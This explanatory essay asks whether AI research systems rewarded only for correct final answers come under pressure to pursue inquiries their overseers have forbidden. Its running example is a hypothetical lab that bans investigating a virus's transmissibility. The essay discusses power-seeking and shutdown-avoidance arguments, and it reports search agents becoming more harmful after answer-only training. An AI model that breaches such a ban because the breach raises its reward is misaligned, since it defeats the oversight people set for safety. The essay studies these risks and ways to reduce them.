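# Forbidden Subquestions in AI Systems Rewarded for Answering Fixed Research Questions

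## Fixed questions, subquestions and forbidden inquiries

Developers can give an AI research system an open goal, such as progress in a field, or a fixed question. A fixed question is a single research question written down in advance, and the task ends when the system answers it. Developers often pair it with an answer reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on how the system reached it.

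In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an AI system which of several vaccine designs will protect against future strains of a virus, V. The laboratory also forbids the system from investigating which changes would make V spread more easily, since someone could misuse that knowledge.

At first sight the rule hardly seems necessary. Nobody asked about the spread of V. The system earns nothing for surprising discoveries along the way, and once it has given its answer it is done. A surveyor with one field to measure has, one would think, no business in the neighbour's field. (The surveyor may still want to walk across it to get there, and that is roughly the worry.)

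Open-ended research does not seem confined in this way. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch loop, in which an agent proposes a code change, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if a score improves. The loop has no final score. Fujimura (2026) went further in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* and let the agent choose the question.

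### Questions inside the question

In linguistics, *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) says that one question entails a second if every proposition that answers the first also answers the second. "What do you like?" entails "What food do you like?", because a complete answer to the first also answers the second. Roberts calls the entailed question a subquestion. A constituent subquestion is a subquestion of a fixed question in this sense, so any complete answer to the fixed question also answers it.

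A complete answer to the vaccine question amounts to a table that lists the strains that will circulate and shows whether each design protects against each strain. "Does design 1 protect against strain 3?" is a constituent subquestion because its answer is one cell of that table. "Which changes would make V spread more easily?" doesn't correspond to any cell, since the table can be complete and correct without explaining why strain 3 became common. But answering it would help fill in the table, because changes that help V spread are more likely to appear in future strains. That makes it an instrumental subquestion, one that no one asked but whose answer helps the system answer the fixed question.

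Most instrumental subquestions are harmless. For example, a careful system would want to know how reliable the laboratory's test for protection is, though no one asked that either. A ban could also fall on a constituent subquestion, but that would be odd. If the laboratory forbade the system to find out anything about strain 3, it would be asking for a table and forbidding the system to fill in one of the columns. A ban on an instrumental subquestion leaves the task possible, though perhaps harder.

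The entailment depends on the answers being complete. Roberts notes that it can run the other way with partial answers. If the laboratory wants only the name of the best design, the reply "design 2" leaves open whether design 1 works against strain 3, so that cell of the table becomes an instrumental subquestion instead of a constituent one. Roberts also grants that the questions people ask in sequence may be connected only through what they already know about the context. Someone who knew enough virology might infer something about spread from a bare list of future strains. Formal accounts of what a question is about try to draw these distinctions more exactly.

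The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built a model of inquiry on questions that serve other questions. *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning* (Genot and Gulz, 2016) describes it as a game in which an inquirer puts "small" questions to Nature to answer a "big" one. One of Hintikka's favourite illustrations is the Sherlock Holmes story in which someone steals the racehorse Silver Blaze and kills its trainer. Inspector Gregory asks the usual questions about his suspect, Simpson, and finds that he had a motive, an opportunity and a weapon, and was at the scene. Holmes asks about the watchdog. It made no noise during the night, so the visitor was someone it knew well. That rules out Simpson, because a stable-boy had set the dog on him only the evening before. Nobody had asked Holmes to look into the dog, and the thief's name alone would not show whether it had barked.

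In this model, the inquiry ends when the answers so far, together with the inquirer's background assumptions, single out one answer to the big question. Until then, the inquirer may ask any small question that comes to mind, provided its presuppositions are in place, and a small question can open a sub-inquiry that temporarily suspends the main one. A fixed big question therefore determines when the inquiry ends without specifying which small questions the inquirer asks along the way.

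The laboratory could write out the small questions too, but the system would then have less autonomy. Genot and Gulz argue from the model's formal results that teachers cannot guarantee that pupils arrive at a given piece of knowledge without taking away nearly all of the pupils' autonomy. Something similar is probably true of research systems. A laboratory that already knew the right small questions would have much less use for a system that thinks of its own.

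### What a ban can target

A forbidden inquiry is a line of investigation that the system's rules exclude, regardless of its purpose. The definition has to set purpose aside because the purpose would be good in the vaccine case. But a rule about dangerous knowledge can forbid carrying out the inquiry, possessing its result, or disclosing its result.

The 2012 dispute over H5N1 bird flu involved two of these restrictions at once. According to Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu*, an international coalition of flu researchers agreed to halt work on a highly contagious form of the virus adapted to mammals, and two manuscripts on how to modify the virus stayed unpublished for the time being. The halt stopped an inquiry, while withholding the manuscripts restricted disclosure of what the researchers had already found. The reasons for the two restrictions also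 differ. The *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* from the NSABB, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity, explains that open communication can make results available to people who misuse them, whereas laboratory work on a pathogen carries a risk of release even if nobody publishes anything.

A more recent American rule directly targets carrying out the inquiry. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and withdraws federal money from it. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the prohibition covers research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial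 risk of achieving certain outcomes, including greater transmissibility, where the consequences for society could be significantly negative. Good intentions therefore don't exempt research from the prohibition. However, the policy mostly doesn't cover purely computational research, so an AI system that only searched and calculated would largely fall outside it. The laboratory's rule about V is stricter in that respect.

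By default, a ban on an inquiry here means a ban on carrying it out. Such a ban is useful because an inquiry that never happens produces no result for anyone to steal or publish. Banning possession of the result matters when a system can have it without inquiring, perhaps because a paper in its training data contained it, or when an outsider might copy the system's files. Banning disclosure matters whenever people read what the system writes. A ban on disclosure alone would let the system investigate the spread of V as long as it kept the findings out of its answer. This gap is important for oracles, which are AI systems whose designers want them to affect the world only through their answers to questions.

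### Training on checkable answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Reinforcement learning improves the model by trial and error. The model produces an output, receives a reward, and shifts towards outputs that earned more. When the questions have checkable answers, as in mathematics, a program can mark them, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not use the human feedback that an earlier method relied on.

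In outline, the model receives a question and writes several complete attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The program compares each final answer with a reference answer or, if the task was to write code, runs a set of tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) sets out the simplest scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explains. If one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling the right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below.

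This arithmetic ignores the steps between the question and the answer. In the words of *F-GRPO* (2026), "the reward depends only on final correctness". *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same reward, for example +1 if the answer is correct and -1 if it is wrong. A pointless or rule-breaking step therefore gets as much credit as a brilliant one if the final answer is right and the developers have not added a separate penalty.

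The vaccine question does not fit this scheme well, because nobody has a reference answer about strains that do not exist yet. Developers would have to train the system on other questions with known answers, or construct a reward some other way. *Soft-SVeRL* addresses how to construct one for tasks without an exact check. The choice makes little difference here, as long as the reward depends only on the answer.

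The models discussed so far only write, but a research agent also acts and decides what to do next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to build one whose input is a single research question, such as how the length of a warm-up phase affects a certain kind of training. The agent comes up with the other questions itself as it searches the literature, forms hypotheses, writes and runs code for its experiments, analyses the data and tries again with different settings when an experiment fails.

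*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has a similar division of labour. While testing a hypothesis, a coordinating component called the "director" can send questions that arise to a separate model that searches the literature. Another component runs statistical tests and follows up intermediate results. In the experiments, the director used the literature search in only one trial, so we can't infer from an agent's design how many side inquiries it will make.

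Developers can train such agents on checkable answers too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with fewer than a billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its average rate of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks rose from about 9 per cent to between 27 and 31 per cent, and to 35 per cent in the best run. Rewards with partial credit worked better than all-or-nothing rewards, under which a search earns credit only through the answer it leads to.

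### Pressure

A permitted route is a way of reaching the answer that contains no forbidden inquiry. Pressure can then be defined as a difference:

*pressure = expected reward of the best route that includes the forbidden inquiry − expected reward of the best permitted route*

Suppose, using invented figures, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the best permitted route gives the system a 60 per cent chance of being right. If investigating the spread of V would raise that chance to 75 per cent, the pressure is 0.15. If the permitted route already gives 75 per cent, the pressure is zero. The pressure can also be negative, for example when the forbidden inquiry takes time that the system needed for something better.

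Philosophy has a closely related idea. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, describes "zetetic pressure", from a Greek word for seeking. Her principle is that anyone who wants to figure out a question ought to take the necessary means to do so. In her example, someone spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building and ignores nearly everything else happening in the street to get the count right. A fixed question does confine inquiry in this way, since anything that has no bearing on the answer is a distraction. But by the same principle, the counter ought to find the architect's drawings if that were the only way to get the number.

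Friedman's principle covers only necessary means, so it would not apply to a forbidden inquiry whenever some permitted route would also yield the answer. But she says that she is partial to a stronger version, on which one should take the best means. An answer reward is much closer to that version, since training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it is necessary. Other philosophers dispute parts of her picture. *On instrumental zetetic normativity* argues that she misdescribes the instrumental norms of inquiry, and that reasons to take the means to an answer can come from practical ends as well as epistemic ones. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* (2021) tries to remove the conflict she finds between norms of inquiry and ordinary norms of belief, while still holding that a reason to figure out a question is a reason to take means to figuring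 it out. These disagreements are about what inquirers ought to do, so they do not affect the size of the pressure, which is a difference between two expected rewards.

It is also a property of the task, which consists of the question, the reward and the means available for answering. Whether a given system yields to it is a separate, empirical matter. A system may never discover the useful inquiry, or earlier training may have taught it to refuse consistently.

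The limited evidence is mixed. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes its own search queries, rewarding it for matching the correct final answer, with a small penalty for bad formatting. They then tested it on harmful requests. Before this training, 27.3 per cent of its outputs were harmful. Training with the PPO algorithm raised the figure to 36.3 per cent, while training with GRPO lowered it to 20.0 per cent. The GRPO runs included an extra stabilising term, so the choice of algorithm may not fully explain the difference. The requests were also harmful from the start, whereas the laboratory's request for a vaccine is innocent and only a step towards the answer is forbidden.

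## Why a reward for one answer gives value to other inquiries

An answer reward gives nothing for curiosity, so it is not obvious why it should favour any inquiry that the rules exclude. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Expected reward rises with the chance that the final answer is correct.
2. Some forbidden inquiry would raise that chance above what the best permitted route achieves.
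3. The reward does not depend on the route.
4. So the forbidden inquiry has positive value under the reward, which is to say that the pressure is positive.
5. Training or planning that pursues reward will tend to find the inquiry.

An answer reward, by definition, does not depend on the route to the answer. If the laboratory takes off points for investigating the spread of V, it is using a different reward. The link between reward and correctness is nearly as secure, provided that whoever marks the answer can recognise a correct one. For answers about future strains, it could take years before anyone can. Until then, the system is rewarded for an answer that convinces the marker, and knowledge about spread has value only if it makes the answer more convincing. The more doubtful steps are the claim that the permitted routes fall short and the inference from an inquiry's value to the system's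 behaviour.

### Free information

The argument is based on a general theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises the theorem as showing that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier in an unpublished note, and so did Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

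The proof is short. Suppose someone has to choose between several acts, and can either choose now or first learn the answer to some question at no cost. If she chooses now, she takes the act with the highest expected utility. If she learns first, she can still take that same act whatever she learns, so on average waiting cannot leave her worse off. And if some possible finding would make a different act look better, she would switch and gain by it. In symbols, let A be the correct answer to the fixed question, F the finding of an inquiry, and R(x, A) the reward for answering x. Then

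*E[ max over x of E(R(x, A) | F) ] ≥ max over x of E[ R(x, A) ]*

The left side is the expected reward of answering after the inquiry, and the right side is the expected reward of answering straight away.

Suppose the permitted work leaves a 60 per cent chance that vaccine design 1 is the right answer and a 40 per cent chance that design 2 is. An inquiry into the spread of V has two equally likely results. One raises the chance for design 1 to 85 per cent, so the system answers "design 1". The other lowers it to 35 per cent, so the system switches to design 2 and has a 65 per cent chance of being right. On average, the inquiry raises the system's chance of being right from 60 to 75 per cent, which adds 0.15 to its expected reward if a right answer earns 1. If the two results instead moved the chance for design 1 only to 65 or 55 per cent, the system would answer "design 1" either way, and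 what it learned about V would not increase its expected reward.

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the value of information, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced in 1966. Howard imagined a company preparing a bid and a clairvoyant who could reveal the lowest bid among its competitors. The company should pay the clairvoyant no more than the rise in expected profit from knowing that bid. If inquiries used no resources, the pressure towards a forbidden inquiry would equal the value of its information to a system that already had all the permitted findings.

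Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false" without them. The agent must maximise expected utility and revise its probabilities by conditionalising, which means adopting the probabilities it previously held conditional on what it has now learned. Gathering the evidence must not use up anything the agent values or change the facts that determine whether its acts succeed. Some of these requirements can be relaxed. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents who learn only uncertain things. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that an event's chance is between 40 and 70 per cent.

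No trained network meets these conditions exactly. A model that handles long inputs badly may well do worse after reading more, which a perfect Bayesian never expects to do. So the theorem gives a reason to presume that relevant findings help, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular system. The theorem also requires that the inquiry carry no penalty, which shows how a ban could work. If the laboratory watches the system and stops the task when the system starts to investigate spread, the inquiry carries a penalty and the theorem no longer applies.

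### Counting the value in bits

The value of an inquiry has an exact formula when the reward is a logarithmic score. The system gives a probability for each possible answer, instead of naming a single design, and its reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The reward is 0 if that probability was 1, −1 if it was one half, and −2 if it was one quarter. The system maximises its expected reward by reporting the probabilities it actually holds.

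The entropy of the answer measures how uncertain the answer is:

*H(A) = −Σ Pr(a) log₂ Pr(a)*

The sum runs over the possible answers. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and four equally likely answers make two bits. Let P stand for the permitted findings. H(A|P) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the system has them, and H(A|P,F) is what remains once it has F as well. The difference is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the forbidden finding:

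*I(A;F|P) = H(A|P) − H(A|P,F)*

A system that reports honestly can expect a score of −H(A|P) without the forbidden inquiry and −H(A|P,F) with it. The value of the inquiry is the difference between these scores, I(A;F|P). It cannot exceed H(A|P), because entropy is never negative.

The bound holds for any forbidden inquiry, including ones nobody has thought of. If the permitted findings leave a tenth of a bit of uncertainty, no forbidden discovery about V can be worth more than a tenth of a bit. A laboratory could therefore limit the pressure without listing the dangerous questions, by making the permitted work good enough to leave little uncertainty. How much uncertainty remains depends partly on how hard the question is.

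The logarithmic score also gives value to some findings that are worth nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. The finding that moved the chance for design 1 from 60 per cent to 65 or 55 per cent was worth nothing when only the named design counted, but it is worth just under a hundredth of a bit under the logarithmic score. The more informative finding, which moved the chance to 85 or 35 per cent, is worth about 0.2 bits. Rewarding calibrated probabilities is usually a good idea, but it gives some value to nearly every relevant inquiry.

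Now suppose that there are four designs, that exactly one of them protects, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The system then has two bits of uncertainty about which design is right. A permitted inquiry establishes whether it is one of the first two or one of the last two, which settles one bit. The forbidden inquiry F establishes whether its number is odd or even, which settles the other. The permitted finding alone leaves two designs, and adding F identifies the right one, so F is worth one bit. Under an all-or-nothing reward, F raises the chance of a right answer from 50 to 100 per cent. If someone in the laboratory then devises a second permitted inquiry that also establishes whether the number is odd or even, F becomes worth nothing, even though F itself has not changed.

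Findings can also depend on each other in the opposite way. Let X and Y be two independent claims about V, each with a 50% chance of being true, and suppose that design 1 is right if exactly one of them is true (an exclusive-or) and design 2 is right otherwise. Knowing whether just one of the claims is true gives zero bits of information about which design is right, but knowing whether each is true is enough to determine it.

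Suppose that X is permitted and Y is forbidden. A reviewer who asks whether Y is relevant to the vaccine question, and tests Y by itself, will find that it predicts nothing and conclude that no system has any reason to look into it. Once the system knows X, however, Y is worth a full bit. It does not even need to know X for certain. If permitted work has made it 90 per cent sure of X, learning Y takes its chance of a right answer from 50 to 90 per cent. So permitted progress can create pressure towards a forbidden inquiry as well as remove it, and a list of subquestions, each with its own score for usefulness, can be wrong in both directions. (Real biology is rarely as tidy as a coin toss, but causes that matter only in combination are common enough.)

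### Finding valuable facts in a causal diagram

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real research question. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to identify which facts could have value when only the structure of the problem is known. The method uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what directly influences what. One node stands for the system's decision, here its answer, and another for its utility, here the reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system observes the fact before it decides. To test whether another fact has value of information, one adds an arrow from it to the decision and checks whether the best attainable utility goes up.

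Applying their criterion only requires checking the paths that connect the fact to the utility, without any numbers. Observing W blocks a path that runs through it, as in X → W → Y, or branches out from it, as in X ← W → Y. If two arrows meet at W, as in X → W ← Y, the path starts out blocked, and observing W or anything it influences opens the path. A fact has no value if the decision and the system's other observations block every path from the fact to the part of the utility that the decision affects. If any path stays open, the diagram "admits" value for the fact, meaning that the fact would be worth knowing under some set of probabilities consistent with the arrows. Everitt and colleagues give what they describe as the first correct proof of this last claim.

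Their example is a university that predicts its applicants' grades. In the hypothetical cohort, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of the education, and that influences the grade. If the system sees the school, race has no value of information, because the school blocks the only path from race to the grade. But the predictions still depend on race indirectly, so the designers might hide the school from the system. Hiding it removes the dependence but also opens the path, so race now has value for any system that can obtain it.

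In the vaccine case, the changes that help V spread influence which strains will circulate, and those strains determine which answer is correct. If the system could observe the future strains directly, this path would be blocked and knowledge about spread would have no value. Surveillance data on current strains does not block it, because it gives only indirect evidence of future strains. As with the high school, removing a permitted source can make the forbidden one more valuable, so a laboratory that hid its surveillance data from the system as a precaution might increase the system's incentive to investigate spread.

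As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not show how strong one incentive is compared with another, and someone must already know the causal structure. It can also flag a fact that has no value. In the exclusive-or case, the diagram has an open path from Y to the reward even before the system knows X, so it allows Y to have value, although with two fair coins that value is zero. This is probably the better way to err for someone drawing up a ban, because a small change in what the system believes about X would make Y useful.

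*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier version of part of this work, called a positive value of information an "observation incentive" and presented the criterion as a way to determine what information a system wants. That wording moves rather quickly from saying that a fact has value to saying that a system wants it.

### What an inquirer ought to do

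In philosophy, Jane Friedman's principle that inquirers ought to take the necessary means to answering their questions leads to a similar conclusion. In the exclusive-or case, once the system knows X, it must learn Y to answer the question if nothing else settles it. An inquirer who wants the answer then ought, as an inquirer, to find out about Y.

Friedman uses the principle to show a conflict within epistemology, the theory of knowledge and belief. Many epistemologists accept that people are always permitted to believe what they have excellent evidence for, and to learn whatever they are in a position to know. Yet the person counting the windows of the Chrysler Building must, for the sake of the count, pass up knowledge that these norms permit her to acquire. Some epistemologists go further and hold that people ought to believe what their evidence supports. On that view, she faces two requirements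 that she cannot both meet. Friedman thinks that the principle and these norms about belief and knowledge are all epistemic, which would make epistemic norms inconsistent with one another.

The conflict over V is the reverse, because answering the question requires an inquiry that an outside rule forbids. Friedman leaves room for such rules. Her requirements hold when only considerations of inquiry count, and she says that if the window factory rang to report a welding accident, perhaps the counter should leave her post. A ban on dangerous research could likewise override what answering a question requires. Friedman also mentions a different reading of instrumental principles, on which a person should either take the means or give up the end. A system could then comply by saying that it cannot answer within the rules.

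Neither way out exists under a plain answer reward. The reward doesn't count harms such as welding accidents, and it gives an admission of defeat the same zero as a wrong answer. So the principle matches the reward only because the reward leaves out everything that would limit the principle for a sensible person.

### Costs and substitutes

The formula in bits ignores the work of reasoning, which makes it useless for some questions. In mathematics, the axioms already determine whether a statement has a proof. An ideal reasoner who knows the axioms has no uncertainty, so H(A|P) is zero and the formula assigns no value to any inquiry, permitted or forbidden. But for mathematicians, nearly all the value of an inquiry is in the work it saves.

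In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat computations as actions. A computation's value is the improvement it is expected to bring in the agent's next choice, minus the loss from the time it takes. Accounting for time can lower or raise the pressure towards a forbidden inquiry. An inquiry that would settle the vaccine question but takes a year has no value to a system with a week. But suppose a system with five hours already holds all the relevant data, and could extract the answer in ten hours by a permitted calculation or in one hour by a forbidden one. The forbidden finding contains no information that the data lacked, yet without it the system would have to guess. A laboratory that relied on the bound in bits would miss this pressure.

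So there can be positive pressure toward the forbidden inquiry even if it is just the quickest source of some fact, not the only one. This makes the premise that permitted routes fall short easier to satisfy, but the premise is still empirical and will often be false. A permitted inquiry may settle the same bit, or a general model of the virus may already include whatever the study of spread would add. Or the candidate designs may target a feature that all the strains share, in which case it hardly matters which of them circulate.

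One reply is that dangerous knowledge is likely to be relevant to the question. Knowledge of how V spreads is dangerous because it would let someone predict and control how V behaves, and forecasting future strains also requires prediction. When a ban covers the mechanisms of the question's subject, some overlap seems likely, though it may be small, and a permitted substitute may exist. The reply doesn't apply to a ban on an unrelated topic.

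### From value to behaviour

Nothing so far shows that any system would make the inquiry. Within machine learning, the main challenge to that step is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems that care about reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and putting it away. The robot may come to know that the button exists, but no thoughts about the button have led to reward, so on Turner's account the robot has no reason to seize the button.

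Turner argues that when training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward, it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it.

This is a good objection to the claim that a system will forecast its reward and look for ways to increase it, but training can favour the forbidden inquiry without any such forecast. Suppose half of the attempts include the inquiry and are right 75 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 60 per cent of the time. The average is 67.5 per cent, so attempts with the inquiry score 7.5 points above it on average, and the others 7.5 points below. An algorithm that makes above-average attempts more likely will therefore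 increase the share that include the inquiry, whatever the system cares about. Turner's account, in which reward strengthens what preceded it, leads to the same prediction.

Training can strengthen an inquiry only if the inquiry sometimes occurs. If it appears in one attempt in a hundred and the algorithm compares groups of eight attempts, about one group in thirteen will contain it. Over many thousands of groups, that is probably enough for training to strengthen it. If earlier training has made the inquiry so rare that it never appears, later training can't strengthen it. Turner similarly distrusts theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they assume very thorough exploration. He remarks that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

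His account also suggests another way a forbidden inquiry might come about. Developers will presumably train the system on many questions for which no inquiry is off limits. If finding out how a thing works helps the system predict what it will do, training will strengthen the habit of investigating first. The system may then carry that habit over to the vaccine question, where the ban applies. Its behaviour would then depend more on what helped with past questions than on how useful the inquiry is now, so it might investigate spread when doing so is useless, or overlook it when it would be decisive. Experiments on trained search agents bear on how far such habits carry over.

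Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a system directly according to how its attempts scored. He thinks the main lessons apply more widely, but he grants that the choice of algorithm might matter and says he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about scores, tests and rewards before it receives any reward, so rewards can strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disputed the scope of Turner's claim, replying that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The pressure leads to behaviour most directly in a system that plans by estimating the reward of several lines of research and choosing the best. If its estimates are reasonably accurate and nothing else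 affects the choice, it will choose the forbidden inquiry whenever the pressure is positive.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection to arguments of this form, aimed at the claim that AI agents with very different goals would all seek power. If Anyone Builds It's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* gives a recent version of the idea behind that claim, which is that a superintelligence's final goals are hard to predict, but some of the things it would want as means are not. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) separates two claims that such arguments tend to treat as one. Goal Realization says that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob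 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

The argument about answer rewards makes the same inference, from Goal Realization (the forbidden inquiry has positive value) to Goal Pursuit (a system will tend to make the inquiry). Two of Thorstad's other objections also apply here. He says that the theorems treat agents as both very wise and very foolish, and a system that can work out why the spread of V bears on a vaccine can presumably also understand why the laboratory banned the subject. He also objects that little follows from the theorems about what designers will actually do. Here the designers have written an explicit rule, and they may have trained the system to follow it.

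The argument about answer rewards avoids one weakness that Thorstad finds in the power-seeking theorems. One of the best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that under most ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent can reach, the agent does better by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves no options, so agents would tend to avoid it. Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, counting the ways of shuffling rewards also implies that most agents would go there. The argument about answer rewards involves no such counting, because it starts from one known reward and one inquiry that would increase it.

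This argument also requires much less than the catastrophe that Thorstad doubts. For the power-seeking argument to succeed, agents must want enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Here, a system only has to run one more search, on a subject that looks like ordinary background reading, while doing its assigned job. Scruples that would stop a system from robbing a bank may not stop it from running that search. An answer reward does nothing to build such scruples, but other training may have, and then the outcome depends on how well they survive that reward.

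Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, are more hopeful about means in general. They think a goal pursued only as a means comes with implicit limits. A cook who goes out for an ingredient has reason not to wreck the oven on the way, because the cake needs the oven too. In a busy restaurant, a cook who avoids interfering with other people's subgoals follows a strategy that works for many different final goals. Wentworth and Lorell call such a strategy generally corrigible, which roughly means that it leaves other people able to pursue and correct what they are doing. They then ask whether a mind needs a final goal at all.

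If the system investigates the spread of V only to answer its assigned question, its behavior has some limits. It has no reason to continue once further findings would not improve the answer, and no reason to damage the laboratory's equipment or data, which it also needs. An open-ended interest in V would have no such stopping point. But these limits protect things that serve the answer, and the ban does not serve the answer. The system would also have to avoid interfering with the aims of the laboratory's safety officers, and a reward for the answer gives it no reason to do that. Stopping early also helps little if the first step of the investigation already breaks the ban.

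The limits also depend on the inquiry remaining a means to the answer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards it. A developer would do this by giving extra points for insight into how a virus spreads because such insight usually improves forecasts. The system could then go on collecting insight long after the forecast had stopped improving. Rewarding only the answer avoids this, which is an advantage of fixed questions. But the habits Turner describes could bring back some of the problem if years of training questions had led the system to study mechanisms whether or not the answer requires it.

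## What happens to search queries when only the answer is rewarded

A search agent is a language model that can look things up before it answers. Its queries show which inquiries it makes along the way, so they can reveal habits it learned from an answer reward. Much of the evidence comes from agents trained with Search-R1, a method Bowen Jin and colleagues published in 2025.

The model reads a question and reasons in writing. When it lacks a fact, it writes a query between special markers, and a retrieval program adds the best-matching passages to the text. The model then either searches again or gives its final answer. The basic reward depends only on whether that answer matches the reference answer, so a query earns credit only when the final answer is a match. Training applies only to the text the model wrote, which discourages it from copying the retrieved passages.

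### Harmful answers after harmless training

Zhan and colleagues trained agents this way from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen-2.5. The training set contained 79,168 questions with known answers, some taken from quizzes and others requiring the agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question.

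The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests from three collections, including the 313 in StrongREJECT. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether each output was safe. It agreed with human labels on 89.1 per cent of a sample of 192 outputs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were as follows:

| Version of the model | Harmful outputs on StrongREJECT | Correct answers on TriviaQA (quiz questions) |
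|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search agent, no further training | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Answer-only training with PPO | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| The same, with unsafe queries blocked | 31.1% | 54.6% |
| Answer-only training with GRPO | 20.0% | 54.7% |
| PPO with safety rewards, but none for queries | 5.8% | 54.7% |
| PPO with safety rewards, including one for queries | 0.2% | 54.9% |

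More than half of the rise from 14.3 to 36.3 per cent came before any training, when the model received a search tool and instructions for using it. Training with PPO added the rest and also raised the smaller model's rate from 52.7 to 63.5 per cent.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter agent searched more often when it received harmful requests, and more of its outputs followed at least one query that the judge considered unsafe. Across the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, unsafe searches and harmful outputs tended to occur together. This correlation alone doesn't show that the searches caused the harm, since a model willing to help with a harmful request is also more likely to search for it. But when the researchers gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model passages retrieved with the request itself as the query, 51.0 per cent of its outputs were harmful, so the retrieved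 text probably contributes to the harm.

The GRPO agent, by contrast, became just as good at quiz questions but produced fewer harmful outputs than the untrained agent on all three collections. Besides the extra stabilising term, Zhan and colleagues gave it a heavier penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty might explain why harm did not rise, but it less readily explains why harm fell below the starting point. The agent's safe replies also became less helpful, so it may have learned to refuse more flatly. Whatever the reason, a model can learn to search well from an answer reward without becoming more harmful.

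The size of the rise under PPO also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with the human labels more often, the 7-billion-parameter agent's rate rose from 35.4 per cent before training to 40.6 per cent after. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a third judge and found a rise from 32.3 to 41.9 per cent for the same Qwen model, and from 10.2 to 22.5 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. So a second group has reproduced the rise and also found it in a second model family, though the models are small by current standards.

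### Putting a price on queries

To make the agents safer, Zhan and colleagues mixed 12,204 harmful requests into the training questions. On these requests, a safe final answer earned between 1 and 4 points for helpfulness and an unsafe one lost 1.5. They also gave each query a reward of its own, at the point in the text where the query ends. In words, the rule is:

*query reward = small weight × discount for later queries × (+1 if the judge calls the query safe, −3.5 if it calls it unsafe)*

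The weight was 0.01, and the discount multiplied the reward by 0.9 for each earlier query. An unsafe first query therefore lowered the reward by only 0.035 points, compared with 1.5 for an unsafe answer. Even so, 0.2 per cent of outputs on StrongREJECT were harmful with this term, compared with 5.8 per cent without it. Accuracy on ordinary questions was about the same as after answer-only training.

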